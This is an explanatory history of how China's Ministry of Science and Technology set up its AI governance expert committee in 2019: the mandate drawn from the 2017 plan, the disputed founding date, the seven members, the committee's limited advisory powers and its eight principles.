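# The Founding of China's National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee in 2019

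## What did China's 2017 AI plan ask for on ethics and governance?

The National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会) was a small group of academics and company researchers set up in early 2019 by an office in China's Ministry of Science and Technology. It worked on the law, ethics and international governance of artificial intelligence (AI), and Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, chaired it. The committee's work stems from the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, a programme for the country's AI research and industry up to 2030 that the Chinese government published in July 2017.

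### The plan and the bodies behind it

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the 2017 plan. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) did much of the drafting and was responsible for carrying it out. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, describe MOST as a relatively small ministry that oversees few state companies or industry bodies but controls most of the central government's research money. It had already run the long-standing 863 and 973 state programmes for applied and basic research, which had produced some of the technology underlying AI. In their view, other bodies were as influential, above all the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, which can give out discretionary subsidies.

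MOST's vice-minister Li Meng described the plan's origins at a press briefing on 21 July 2017, the day after its release. According to the transcript (State Council Information Office, 2017), a group of senior scientists and engineers proposed a major national AI research programme in July 2016, and the leadership quickly took up the idea. MOST, the planning agency and the Chinese Academy of Engineering then wrote the text under Vice-Premier Liu Yandong, with several hundred experts contributing. The Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, and an executive meeting of the State Council both approved it.

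Li called the result a "national plan" and a guiding document. In the cover notice, the State Council, China's cabinet, instructs the provinces, the ministries and the agencies directly under it to implement the plan. The plan is not a law. Li's account of its approval does not mention the national legislature, and the text sets no penalties and creates no duties that a court could enforce against a company. Where the State Council wanted binding rules on AI, it told officials to write them.

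### The governance tasks

Most of these instructions are in the plan's fifth chapter, on "guarantee measures", which also covers tax breaks, patents, worker retraining and popular science. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the standard English version, translates the heading of the chapter's first section as "Develop laws, regulations, and ethical norms that promote the development of AI". The section's contents generally reflect the heading's emphasis on promoting AI development.

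The State Council first called for research on civil and criminal liability for AI applications, the protection of privacy and property, and the secure use of information. It also wanted a system for tracing failures to their source and holding a person or firm accountable. The plan called for clarifying the "legal subject" of AI and the related rights, obligations and responsibilities. "Legal subject" could mean the developer, the operator or conceivably the system itself. Officials were also to speed up safety regulations for self-driving vehicles and service robots, where applications were furthest along, to give rapid deployment a legal basis.

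The ethical tasks are vaguer. They include research on the ethics and "behaviour science" of AI, a multi-level structure for ethical judgement, and an ethical framework for collaboration between humans and machines. The most concrete item is a code of conduct. The Chinese original, the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), describes this as a set of moral norms and rules of behaviour for the people who research, develop and design AI products. The English version has "ethical code of conduct and R&D design for AI products", which doesn't mention those people.

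The English translation slightly understates the plan's attention to ethics because several small errors remove references to it. In the opening chapter's list of risks, the Chinese phrase for "social ethics" is translated as "social theories". In the research chapter, a passage on the basic theory of AI law and ethics becomes one about "legal principles", and a closing line on ethical challenges becomes one on "theoretical" challenges. The translators asked readers to send in corrections.

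A separate section of the fifth chapter deals with safety. (The Chinese word, 安全, covers both safety and security, and DigiChina mostly uses the second.) The State Council wanted an open and transparent system of supervision with two tiers. One would hold designers accountable for their designs and the other would supervise applications in use, together covering everything from algorithm to product to deployment. Officials were to set up early-warning monitoring, encourage self-discipline in the industry, and punish data abuse, invasions of privacy and unethical conduct more severely. The section also includes test methods and metrics, a cross-domain testing platform, and safety certification, with attention to a system's complexity, risk, uncertainty and interpretability (how far people can understand why it produces a given output). Officials were to focus mainly on employment in the near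 term and on social ethics in the long term.

The last governance task called for China to take an active part in the global governance of AI, deepen cooperation on international rules, and study problems common to all countries, such as safety supervision and "robot alienation". The State Council did not define "robot alienation". The Chinese word for "alienation" is also used to translate Marx's concept, in which something people have made becomes a power over them, so the drafters probably meant loss of control.

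### Three deadlines

The State Council set dates for some of the plan's ethics and governance goals. The plan has three stages, each with targets for research and industry and one for governance.

| By | Size of the core AI industry | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | over 150 billion yuan | first ethical norms, policies and regulations, in some areas |
| 2025 | over 400 billion yuan | an initial system of laws, ethical norms and policies, plus the ability to assess and control AI safety |
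| 2030 | over 1 trillion yuan | a more complete system of laws, ethical norms and policies |

Unlike the industrial targets, the governance targets have no numbers that an outsider can check. The first is especially easy to meet, since one set of norms and a few regulations, in whichever fields officials chose, would arguably be enough. Still, it gave the government less than three and a half years to produce something it could call ethical norms for AI, and it is the only one of the three deadlines that could have put any pressure on officials in 2018 and 2019.

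### A small part of a large plan

The two sections on law and ethics and on safety supervision take up about 820 of the plan's roughly 20,000 Chinese characters, or some 4 percent. Length is a crude measure of importance, and a few sentences elsewhere bear on the subject, but the plan's structure also suggests that governance was a lower priority. The third chapter, by far the longest, sets out six "focus tasks", none of which is about governance: an open system for AI research and innovation, a smart economy, an intelligent society, military-civilian integration, infrastructure, and a major state research project. The plan covers the code of conduct for AI designers in half a sentence, although this chapter is detailed enough to include smart orchards and smart fisheries.

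Li Meng presented the plan the same way at the briefing. He went through the six tasks and then mentioned law and ethics among the supporting measures, next to intellectual property and popular science. A reporter brought up Baidu's test of a driverless car on a Beijing ring road, which had caused an argument in China. Li replied that AI's effects on the economy and society were on the whole controllable, and that specific policies and regulations would come after in-depth research.

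The State Council did care about the risks. The plan's opening chapter has a full paragraph on them, covering jobs, privacy, law and social ethics, and international relations. One of the plan's four organising ideas is that AI has social as well as technological attributes, so the government has to balance encouragement with reasonable regulation. Li cited that idea in his answer. In both the plan and the briefing, development was to proceed at once, with study alongside it and most of the rules later. Carnegie Endowment (2025) labels the years from 2017 to early 2020 China's "Go-Go Era" in AI, a time of ambitious goals, heavy investment and minimal regulation, with MOST as the key agency.

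### Who was to carry it out

The sixth and last chapter covers organisation. The State Council put an existing leading small group, the one for reform of the science and technology system, at the top. Leading small groups are bodies in which senior officials coordinate policy across the bureaucracy. This one was to settle major questions, supervise the ministries, and push forward the making of AI laws and regulations. MOST was to run the major research project with other ministries.

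The chapter also provides for two new bodies. The first was to be an office inside MOST, directly responsible for implementing the plan. DigiChina's translators called it the AI Plan Implementation Office, and others call it the Promotion Office. The second was a Strategic Advisory Committee, which would study long-term strategic questions about AI and advise on major decisions. The chapter encourages think tanks of all kinds to research AI as well.

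This chapter does not mention a governance or ethics committee. Of the bodies it names, only the leading small group is explicitly connected with law-making, and that group was responsible for all of China's science and technology reform. The State Council also did not say which ministry should write the ethical norms it wanted by 2020. It left the division of tasks, with responsible units and timetables, to later implementation plans. The 2019 committee therefore has a basis in the plan's tasks, but the decision to create a separate body for them came later.

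### The meeting of 15 November 2017

Four months after the plan was published, MOST held a kick-off meeting for it and its major research project. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reconstructed the meeting from official and press reports and dates the creation of both new bodies to that day.

The Promotion Office, which later set up the governance committee, brought together representatives of 15 ministries and commissions. According to Triolo and Goodrich, its job was to coordinate the ministries' work on the plan, including the large research projects, and to lead dealings with the big private technology firms. They add that three organisations from the People's Liberation Army had seats in it. They write that the State Council established the office in September 2017, but in their timeline it was announced at the November meeting. Perhaps the State Council settled the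 arrangement in September and MOST announced it in November.

Wang Zhigang, who became science minister the following March, announced the Strategic Advisory Committee at the meeting. He said it would advise on "major deployments" in AI development. The committee had 27 members. Pan Yunhe of the Chinese Academy of Engineering led it, and 16 other members belonged to that academy or to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Five came from Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, the speech-recognition firm iFlytek and the chip designer Horizon Robotics. The other five were researchers and professors.

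The committee's members were mostly engineers. Triolo and Goodrich list a speciality for each member, including robotics, machine learning, microelectronics, defence electronics and farming technology, along with one immunologist and one city planner. None specialises in law or ethics. The closest is Xue Lan, who later chaired the governance committee and whose entry reads "Technology Globalization, Innovation". Min Wanli, the member from Alibaba, told a Chinese business newspaper that month that the committee would give the government professional, strategic guidance, particularly on developing the AI industry. It is hard to tell how often it did so. Apart from the kick-off, CSET found Chinese press reports of only one event that the full committee attended, a work conference of the Promotion Office on 15 February 2019.

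In the first visible step under the new arrangements, MOST chose four companies to build national "open innovation platforms": Baidu for self-driving, Alibaba for smart cities, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for voice. According to DigiChina's *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance*, the firms gained access to regional projects and public data, and the government expected easier coordination of technical standards in return. In November, MOST's leaders urged government, industry and academia to work together on the dangers to employment, ethics and privacy, according to USITO's *China Launches Implementation of National AI Development Plan*, a short report from an American technology trade group in Beijing. The report does not indicate that they assigned this work to anyone.

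In February 2018, Triolo and Goodrich thought the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, would be the body to concentrate on legal, regulatory and standards questions about AI. An observer at the time might well have expected AI governance to end up outside MOST.

On 31 October 2018 the Politburo held a study session on AI, with a lecture by Gao Wen, a computer scientist on the Strategic Advisory Committee. Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, also gave a speech, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) gives in English from the official report. Most of it concerned core technology and industry. Towards the end, in words very close to those of the 2017 plan, Xi told officials to strengthen research on the legal, ethical and social issues of AI and to establish laws, institutions and ethical principles for its healthy development. Chinese leaders often repeat the language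 of existing plans, so the passage does not prove that the ministries had neglected this work, but it does show that the leadership still regarded the work as unfinished fifteen months after the plan. None of the bodies created in November 2017 had it as their main job.

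## Who set up the committee, when, and how was it announced?

The fullest official statement on the committee's founding is a single sentence in the notice of 17 June 2019 that accompanied the Governance Principles, the committee's eight principles for "responsible AI". According to the notice, the Promotion Office created the committee to promote the healthy development of AI, strengthen research on AI's legal, ethical and social problems, and advance global AI governance. The notice gives no founding date.

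### The ministry or its office?

Most English accounts credit the ministry instead. The state news agency Xinhua did so in May, in a *China Focus* (2019) report from a conference in Tianjin, and DigiChina did so on the day the principles came out. The South China Morning Post repeated it in July 2020 in *Data privacy concerns weigh heavily on China's AI leadership ambitions*. Even Huang Tiejun, who sat on the committee, co-wrote a journal article that credits the ministry with establishing it in 2019, *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020).

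Both versions are defensible. The Promotion Office is part of MOST, so in ordinary usage a committee that the office created is one that the ministry created. Vice-minister Li Meng spoke of it this way on 31 October 2019, when opening a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute. Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019) reported that Li listed what MOST had done to carry out the 2017 plan: the major research project, 15 open innovation platforms, the governance committee and its principles, and six regional pilot zones.

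The notice is the more exact source and the better authority on which body formally created the committee. The difference could matter a little, because a committee created by the office could claim to serve all the ministries represented there, whereas one created by MOST alone would be a single ministry's panel. But there is no sign that any other ministry took part in the decision. TechNode (2019), an English-language site that covers Chinese technology, described the committee as "operating under" MOST, which is consistent with either account.

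### February or March?

The sources also differ on the month. *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (Liu, 2019), a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, gives February 2019, while Xinhua and DigiChina give March.

| Source | Published | Founder named | Founding date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xinhua | May 2019 | MOST | March 2019 |
| Official notice | 17 June 2019 | Promotion Office | none |
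| DigiChina | 17 June 2019 | MOST | March 2019, citing Xue Lan |
| Liu | June 2019 | none | February 2019 |
| Wu and colleagues | 2020 | MOST | 2019 |
| South China Morning Post | July 2020 | MOST | more than a year earlier |

The case for March is somewhat stronger. Xinhua's report is the earliest of these sources, published at most about eleven weeks after the founding. It mentions the founding just before a statement it attributes to the science minister, Wang Zhigang, but doesn't explicitly attribute the date to him. DigiChina attributes the date to Xue, the committee's chairman, but doesn't say where or when he gave it. The two sources may not be independent, since DigiChina also knew of Wang's remarks in May and could have drawn on the same press coverage.

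Liu gives no source for the February date, but it isn't easy to dismiss, because Liu could have got it from someone who knew. Liu covered the release of the principles, where committee members and ministry staff answered questions, and quotes Xue and two other members.

The Promotion Office, which founded the governance committee, held a work conference on February 15 that would also fit the month Liu gives. CSET knew of the conference from MOST's website. Xue presumably attended as a member of the Strategic Advisory Committee, which MOST had announced at a similar meeting.

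It is unknown whether the office announced the governance committee at the conference. CSET's account of the day doesn't mention an announcement, but CSET was profiling the other committee and had little reason to include one.

The sources may give different months because the office decided to create the committee in February, perhaps at the conference, and the committee began work in March. The usual Chinese verb for founding a body, 成立, can refer to either the decision to create it or the formal launch, so both months could be correct. The conflicting dates for the Promotion Office may have the same explanation.

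No document confirms this inference. If it is right, the ministry's full record of the 15 February conference should include the decision, and the committee's first meeting or formal launch should fall in March. Alternatively, Liu may have made a mistake. If only one of the two months is correct, March is more likely, but the evidence firmly supports only "early 2019".

### The first meeting

The date of the first meeting would help, but it has not been found either. The only mention found of the meeting is DigiChina's remark that Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and AI scientist who was not a member, "reportedly" submitted written recommendations for it. DigiChina does not describe them.

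The first meeting probably took place between mid-February and mid-May. According to Wang, the committee was already drafting its principles by 16 May, and it would be odd to start drafting before meeting. These dates are consistent with a March meeting but don't establish one. Lee's submission also suggests that some people in the industry knew of the committee early on, possibly before the ministry had said much about it publicly.

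### How the news came out

Wang had a good opportunity to announce the committee on 8 March 2019, when he took questions from reporters in the "minister's passage" of the Great Hall of the People in Beijing during the annual session of China's legislature. According to *Expanded intl cooperation on AI research coming* (Zhang, 2019) in China Daily, Wang said that AI was no longer confined to the laboratory, that people worried about its effect on privacy, and that the technology was developing faster than law, ethics and public governance. Wang said China would do more research towards new laws and regulations and work with other countries on the ethical and social problems.

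Those are close to the aims that the June notice later gave for the committee, which Zhang's article does not mention. If the Promotion Office had publicly launched the committee three weeks earlier, one would expect the minister to mention it. However, the article is short and Zhang may have left it out, so the omission is at best weak evidence that MOST was not yet publicising the committee.

The earliest dated public mention found so far is a Xinhua report of 16 May, the day Wang spoke at the World Intelligence Congress in Tianjin, which MOST helped to organise. Xinhua reported that MOST had set up "a committee for AI governance" in March and that, according to Wang, the committee was drafting a governance code for release soon. The report does not give the committee's full name or identify its chairman or members.

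Wan Gang, Wang's predecessor as minister, told the same congress that China was still at an early stage in studying the ethics of AI. The European Union had already published its guidelines for ethical AI in April, and a Japanese speaker in Tianjin presented Japan's existing social principles for AI.

The committee published its principles a month later, on Monday 17 June. Committee members and ministry staff presented them together, and China Daily posted Zhang's report, *New principles in place for future AI growth* (2019), that afternoon. DigiChina released an English translation with a list of the members the same day. Many readers, particularly outside China, must have learned of the committee and its first product at the same time.

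This was a much quieter start than the Strategic Advisory Committee had, and the reason isn't clear. MOST may have seen the new body as a minor working group, or it may have preferred to wait until the committee had produced something before publicizing it.

No founding notice, charter or letter of appointment for the committee has turned up. The closest substitute is the June notice, which was written at least two and a half months after the committee was founded, to introduce a different document. Later reference works have not supplied the missing details. The OECD's database of national AI policies, for example, leaves the start year blank in its entry for the committee. A ministry document from February or March 2019 would probably settle the question.

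### One committee, several English names

The committee has one Chinese name, 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会, and at least five English ones. The Chinese name begins with the words for "national", "new generation artificial intelligence" (a phrase from the title of the 2017 plan) and "governance". Translators differ mainly over the last part, 专业委员会, which means a specialised or professional committee. Chinese learned societies often use the same term for their subject sections.

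DigiChina's translation, "National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee", is a little free, because the committee's Chinese name does not use 专家, the word for "expert". The translation does convey that the members were specialists and not officials.

The committee's own English text, *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), is signed "National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence". Liu, TechNode, and Wu and colleagues all use this name. It omits the word for "specialised" and puts "national" next to "governance", so a reader who doesn't know Chinese could easily mistake the committee for a regulator. Liu also wrongly calls it "the AI branch of the Chinese government", when it is a small committee under one ministry's office.

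Other English versions of the name are closer to the Chinese. China Economic Review's *China issues AI governance principles*, which relays a Xinhua report, uses "national professional committee on next generation AI governance". The South China Morning Post uses "National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Committee". The OECD's database lists the committee twice, as "National Governance Committee" and "Specialist Committee", with the same Chinese name in both entries. Anyone counting China's AI governance bodies from English sources could count this one twice.

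The committee's English names are also easy to confuse with that of the Strategic Advisory Committee, which has "new generation artificial intelligence" in its title too. The Chinese titles are easier to tell apart because the Strategic Advisory Committee's includes the words for "strategy" and "advisory" (战略咨询), while the governance committee's includes the word for "governance".

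## What was the committee asked to do, who sat on it, and what power did it have?

When the committee published its principles in June 2019, the official notice gave the committee's broad aims as healthy development, research and global governance. Xue Lan, the chairman, described the job in more practical terms that month. According to DigiChina, he said that MOST had set up the committee to research policy recommendations for AI governance and identify areas for international cooperation.

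The two accounts are compatible. The notice describes what the Promotion Office hoped to achieve, while Xue's account is closer to what the members would actually do. Xue was more modest about the international work, since finding areas for cooperation is a much smaller job than advancing AI governance worldwide. Xue's account also implies that someone in government would receive the policy recommendations, but neither account identifies the recipient or gives a timetable.

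The notice mentions one specific assignment, drafting the principles, which it calls the committee's "key work" for the year (今年的重点工作). The wording suggests that the committee had other work planned for 2019, but no work plan has turned up.

### How closely the mandate follows the 2017 plan

The Promotion Office took most of the mandate's wording from the section on laws, regulations and ethical norms that opens the fifth chapter of the 2017 plan.

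| 2017 plan | June 2019 notice |
|---|---|
| strengthen research on legal, ethical and social issues related to AI (加强人工智能相关法律、伦理和社会问题研究) | strengthen research on AI's legal, ethical and social issues (加强人工智能法律、伦理、社会问题研究) |
| establish laws, regulations and an ethical framework to ensure AI's healthy development | promote the healthy development of new-generation AI |
| actively take part in the global governance of AI (积极参与人工智能全球治理) | actively promote the global governance of AI (积极推动人工智能全球治理) |

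In Chinese, the phrases in the first row are identical except for the word 相关 ("related") and a conjunction. In the last row, the verb changes from "take part in" to "promote". This difference probably doesn't mean much, since Chinese officials use both verbs freely, though it could reflect greater ambition.

The more important change is in the middle row, where the State Council wanted officials to do the research and then establish laws and an ethical framework. The office kept the research and the phrase "healthy development" but dropped the instruction to establish anything, as one would expect for a panel of outside experts, who could not pass laws.

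The office also left out the more specific tasks in the same section of the plan, such as liability rules, the code of conduct for AI designers and preparations for emergencies. The committee could have taken up any of these as a "legal, ethical or social" problem, but the notice didn't require it to.

The mandate leaves out two neighbouring sections of the plan, one on safety supervision and the other on technical standards. In DigiChina's translation, the State Council asks for standards on interoperability, network security and privacy protection, among other subjects, and encourages Chinese companies to join or lead the writing of international ones.

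Other official or semi-official Chinese bodies were already working on AI standards and had begun to address ethics. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, an analysis by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, describes a 2018 white paper on AI standardisation by the Chinese Electronics Standards Institute. The white paper recommended three ethical considerations: human interest, liability, and consistency between rights and responsibilities. The committee's mandate gave it no control over these other bodies.

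### The seven members

DigiChina's list of the members is the only full one found so far.

| Member | Institution in 2019 | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Xue Lan (chairman) | Tsinghua University | public policy |
| Li Renhan | Shanghai University | not stated |
| Huang Tiejun | Peking University | AI |
| Gao Qiqi | East China University of Political Science and Law | political science |
| Zeng Yi | Chinese Academy of Sciences | AI |
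| Zhou Bowen | JD.com, an online retailer | AI, especially language |
| Yin Qi | Megvii, a facial-recognition company | AI, especially images |

The official notice names no members, so the list has to be checked against scattered Chinese sources, which confirm four of the seven. Tsinghua University's Chinese biography of Xue gives his title as the committee's director (主任). Liu, reporting for the state broadcaster, quotes Zeng and Li as members. So does Zhang (2019) in *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications*, a longer China Daily article than the one posted on the day of the launch. Dou (2020) identifies Gao as a member in *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says*, a report for the Shanghai business outlet Yicai. Zeng also lists the post, starting in 2019, on the website of the research project BrainCog.

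DigiChina's list is the only direct evidence found for Huang, Zhou and Yin. It is probably right about them, since it is right about the other four.

The size of the committee is less certain. A biography of Gao on the website of Donner, a Dutch bookseller, describes him as "one of the eight members" but doesn't name the others. The biography is undated, so an eighth person may have joined after June 2019. DigiChina could also have missed someone, or Gao's biographer could have miscounted.

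The members were a more varied group than the Strategic Advisory Committee, which engineers dominated. Xue has a doctorate in engineering and public policy from Carnegie Mellon University and helped lead Tsinghua's school of public policy from 2000 to 2018, finally as dean. His research covers science policy, crisis management and global governance. Gao directs an institute of political science and planned an index of how far countries participate in global governance. Both were well suited to the international half of the mandate, as was Zeng, who belonged to two World Economic Forum councils and joined a World Health Organization expert group on AI ethics in 2019.

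The committee's expertise was weakest in law, the first of the three subjects in its mandate. None of the seven members is clearly a legal scholar. Gao's university specialises in law, but his own post is in political science, and the reports from June 2019 don't give Li's field. The list also includes no serving official and nobody from a consumer group or trade union.

At least four of the seven worked in AI research or the AI industry, which may have been both a strength and a weakness. Zeng told China Daily that many AI scientists and engineers have no training in judging the long-term social and economic effects of what they build. That is a good reason to include people like Xue and Gao, and arguably to have included more of them.

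### Companies at the table

Two of the committee's seven members came from companies, though China Daily described the members only as experts from universities and research institutions. That was a larger share than on the Strategic Advisory Committee, where five of 27 members came from companies. None of the companies on the advisory committee had a seat on this one.

Involving companies made practical sense because people who build and sell AI systems know which demands a firm can meet, and voluntary principles achieve little unless firms adopt them. Li Renhan made a similar case to China Daily, saying that AI experts should talk with legislators and entrepreneurs to produce timely rules that limit the harm from AI and keep its benefits. Megvii published principles for its own conduct, and MERICS's *Various Chinese actors have tackled AI ethics issues* (2023), a timeline of events since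 2017, includes them as the company's "Core Principles of our AI Practice". It is unknown whether Yin's seat on the committee had anything to do with these principles.

JD.com and Megvii had a potential conflict of interest. JD.com holds data on its shoppers and Megvii's technology identifies people by their faces, so both had a stake in how strict any guidance on privacy would be. Privacy was a contested issue in China at the time. The MERICS timeline also includes the country's first civil lawsuit over facial recognition and a public backlash against ZAO, a face-swapping app.

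The academics also had ties to industry. By October 2019 Huang Tiejun was head of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the city government backed. According to Huanqiu, the institute had set up one joint laboratory with Megvii, on model design and image perception, and another with JD.com, on dialogue systems. Zhou Bowen directed the JD.com laboratory. Three of the seven members therefore belonged to organisations that were doing research together. Such ties are common in a small field and there is no sign of anything improper, but they make it harder to treat the five scholars as independent of the industry that the other two members came from.

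None of this shows that the firms weakened the committee's work. No minutes or drafts are public, so outsiders can't tell who argued for what. Xue, at least, publicly criticised the industry. In June 2020, a year after the principles came out, he told Yicai that Chinese AI companies should minimise their access to user data and better protect what they already had. Dou's report of the remark doesn't single out any company.

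Companies also normally had seats in this area of Chinese policy. *China's Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Development in an Emergent Community of Practice* (2022) traces the country's approach to ethical AI to a fairly stable group of people from government, universities and the private sector, led by the government. If that is right, the ministry probably had more influence over the committee than either company did.

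### Where the committee stood in the ministry

The governance committee sat below the Promotion Office and beside the Strategic Advisory Committee. It probably had lower standing than the advisory committee, which was included in the 2017 plan and publicly launched by the incoming science minister. The governance committee was not in the plan and had no such launch.

The two committees also differed in scope. The advisory committee covered the whole AI programme, both plans and projects, according to Murphy, who compiled its members' profiles for CSET. The governance committee dealt with one part of the programme.

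Xue is the only person on both lists. As a member of the advisory committee, he could in principle raise questions of law and ethics while its engineers discussed research projects, and report on those projects to the governance committee. But this link was personal, and no document found so far requires the two committees to consult each other.

MOST had at least one other body in the field, a research centre for the development of new-generation AI, where Zeng had been an invited expert since 2018. It is unclear how the centre and the committee shared the work.

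Vice-minister Li Meng's speech at the Beijing Academy's conference on 31 October 2019 is the best evidence of how the ministry saw the committee. Li listed it alongside the major research project, the open innovation platforms and the six pilot zones. Local governments would use the zones, in Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin, Shenzhen, Hangzhou and Hefei, for technology demonstrations, policy trials and social experiments.

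Li treated the committee as a real part of the programme, but the other items on the list were much bigger. The research project had a budget, large companies supported the platforms, and city governments supported the pilot zones. The committee had seven or eight people with jobs elsewhere. Li said that the committee and its principles showed China's "basic attitude" towards developing responsible AI, which suggests they were partly a message to the public and other countries.

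Later in the speech, Li said that strong AI, meaning systems with general human-like intelligence, was still far off, and warned against fearing it as if it were imminent. He also called for attention to AI's effects on ethics, law and society. This was the committee's subject, though Huanqiu's report doesn't connect his remark with the committee.

The pilot zones may have been the committee's best chance of putting its ideas into practice. Zeng told the state broadcaster in June that Beijing and Shanghai had become the first two zones and that people would see "more concrete ways" of applying the principles there. Any such measures would have depended on the local governments.

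Some later writers rank the committee far higher. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), a comparison of AI governance in several jurisdictions, calls it the "apex for AI policy", established under the State Council, with representatives of MOST and the Cyberspace Administration of China among its members. The 2019 evidence contradicts this. The Promotion Office founded the committee, and DigiChina's list contains no ministry representatives. The description fits the Promotion Office somewhat better, since ministries had seats there, so the paper may have confused the two. It also attributes the 2017 plan to the National Development and Reform Commission, but the State Council issued it. Ministry representatives could have joined the committee after 2019, but no source found so far reports that.

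### Advice and binding rules

The committee could study problems, advise the government and draft texts, but no evidence has been found that it could make binding rules. The notice presents the principles as guidance, calling them "a framework and guide to action". Neither the notice nor Xue's account gives the committee power to license a product, inspect a company, hear a complaint or fine anyone.

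Binding rules on AI have come from ministries and regulators. *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored* (Sheehan, 2022) distinguishes MOST's work on ethical principles from the Cyberspace Administration's rules for companies. On 3 April 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other agencies issued trial measures on the ethical review of AI research and technology, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. Digital Watch's *China sets trial ethics rules for AI science and technology activities* notes that the measures include provisions on supervision and legal responsibility. The committee's known founding documents contain no similar provisions.

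The committee had no legal powers, and its main source of influence was probably its link to the ministry. It signed the principles in its own name, but MERICS credits MOST with issuing them and calls them the most official statement of China's approach to AI ethics up to that point. Companies and local officials may well have read them the same way.

Little is known about how that link worked from day to day, and no budget, staff list or rules of procedure have turned up. The members all had other posts, so they presumably served part-time and relied on MOST for administrative help. The only clue to who provided that help is a June 2019 news report, republished by the Pakistani outlet Technology Times, in which Zhang Xu, deputy director of MOST's strategic planning department, explains how the principles had gone through online suggestions, expert reviews and consultation. Zhang's department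 may have supported the committee, or Zhang may just have been the official available to comment. The committee most likely reported to the Promotion Office, judging by who founded it.

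## What did the committee produce, and did it keep its role?

Only two texts by the committee have been found: the Governance Principles of 17 June 2019 and the longer Ethical Norms of 25 September 2021. Neither is binding. At least one later set of rules draws on the Ethical Norms, but other bodies wrote it, and by 2026 the government had given the lead on AI ethics to a different ministry.

### The eight principles

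The official notice describes the principles as a broad consensus reached through online suggestions, expert discussion and consultation, but does not say who was consulted or how many suggestions were received. The work took four and a half months at most, since the Promotion Office founded the committee no earlier than February.

The eight principles are harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusion and sharing, respect for privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance. Each is a short paragraph of general advice to everyone involved in developing AI.

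Much of this was standard by 2019. Wu and colleagues describe how researchers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence compared more than 20 well-known sets of AI principles and found five recurring themes: security and privacy, safety and reliability, transparency, accountability, and fairness. The committee covered all five. Its warning against data and platform monopolies and its call to narrow the gaps between regions are further from these common themes.

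Three of the principles bear most directly on the committee's purpose. Under "safety and controllability", developers should keep making AI systems more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, so that people gradually become able to audit, supervise, trace and trust them. The principle also calls for the ability to assess and control AI safety, which was one of the 2017 plan's targets for 2025. The Promotion Office had left safety supervision out of the committee's mandate, so the members went a little beyond their brief here.

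The word "gradually" was realistic. Wu and colleagues surveyed the techniques that such a principle would need and concluded in 2020 that they weren't mature enough for widespread commercial use, so a company that sincerely wanted to follow the principle would have struggled to do so. Engineers can test a system's robustness by altering inputs too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the system err. They can also try to prove mathematically that a system's outputs will meet a specification for every possible input, but this is very hard for neural networks even when the specification is simple. To trace a decision, an auditor needs a record of the data, the model and the steps behind it, and few researchers had worked on that.

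"Open collaboration" covers the international half of the mandate. The committee wanted dialogue leading to a broadly agreed international framework for AI governance, "with full respect for each country's principles and practices" (DigiChina's translation). That condition would let each government keep its own approach while negotiating a shared one. The committee didn't propose a forum, a partner or a first topic in this paragraph.

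"Agile governance" means, roughly, that regulators should act early and correct themselves often. Xue Lan explained the idea at a public meeting on Capitol Hill in April 2026, which his institute at Tsinghua University, I-AIIG, recorded in *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). Xue said that regulation is always slower than technology, so governments should act quickly and fill gaps later instead of trying to be comprehensive. He said officials and companies should work together rather than try to outwit each other. He also said that where a nudge may work, regulators should try it before heavy punishment, unless there is a clear danger to the public interest. Xue gave this account seven years after the committee was founded, and other members may have understood the term differently in 2019.

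The same principle ends with a call for continued research on the potential risks of more advanced AI. That was fairly far-sighted for 2019, when Vice-minister Li Meng still considered strong AI a long way off. No research by the committee on the subject has turned up, but Xue and another member, Zeng Yi, spoke at the 2026 meeting in Washington, which was about existential risk from AI.

The committee's own English text differs slightly from the Chinese. In the Chinese, developers should eliminate bias and discrimination, and the English adds "as much as possible". The English also mentions the United Nations' sustainable development goals, where the Chinese has only sustainable development. Both English versions have "human rights" in the first principle, but the Chinese phrase, 人类权益, is closer to "people's rights and interests" and isn't the standard term, 人权. MERICS cautions that the reference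 to human rights doesn't imply support for liberal democratic values. The Chinese wording is another reason not to read much into it, although the committee did use the standard term in 2021.

### Two earlier texts from May 2019

Two other Chinese groups released AI principles the month before the committee published its own. Danit Gal, a technology adviser to a United Nations panel, compares all three texts in an essay for Nesta, a British innovation foundation.

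The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence drafted the Beijing AI Principles with MOST's backing. They cover research and development, use, governance and long-term planning, and Gal considers them more detailed and practical than most AI principles. They also include "optimising symbiosis", which Zeng, one of the drafters, traces to the Chinese philosophical concept of harmony. The committee's "human-machine harmony" is a closely related idea.

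Zeng also led the academy's research centre on AI ethics and governance, according to MERICS. It isn't clear whether Huang Tiejun, the academy's head, helped write the academy's principles. The committee mainly added official standing. Gal finds considerable similarity between its text and the academy's, which is unsurprising because the two bodies had two members and a sponsoring ministry in common.

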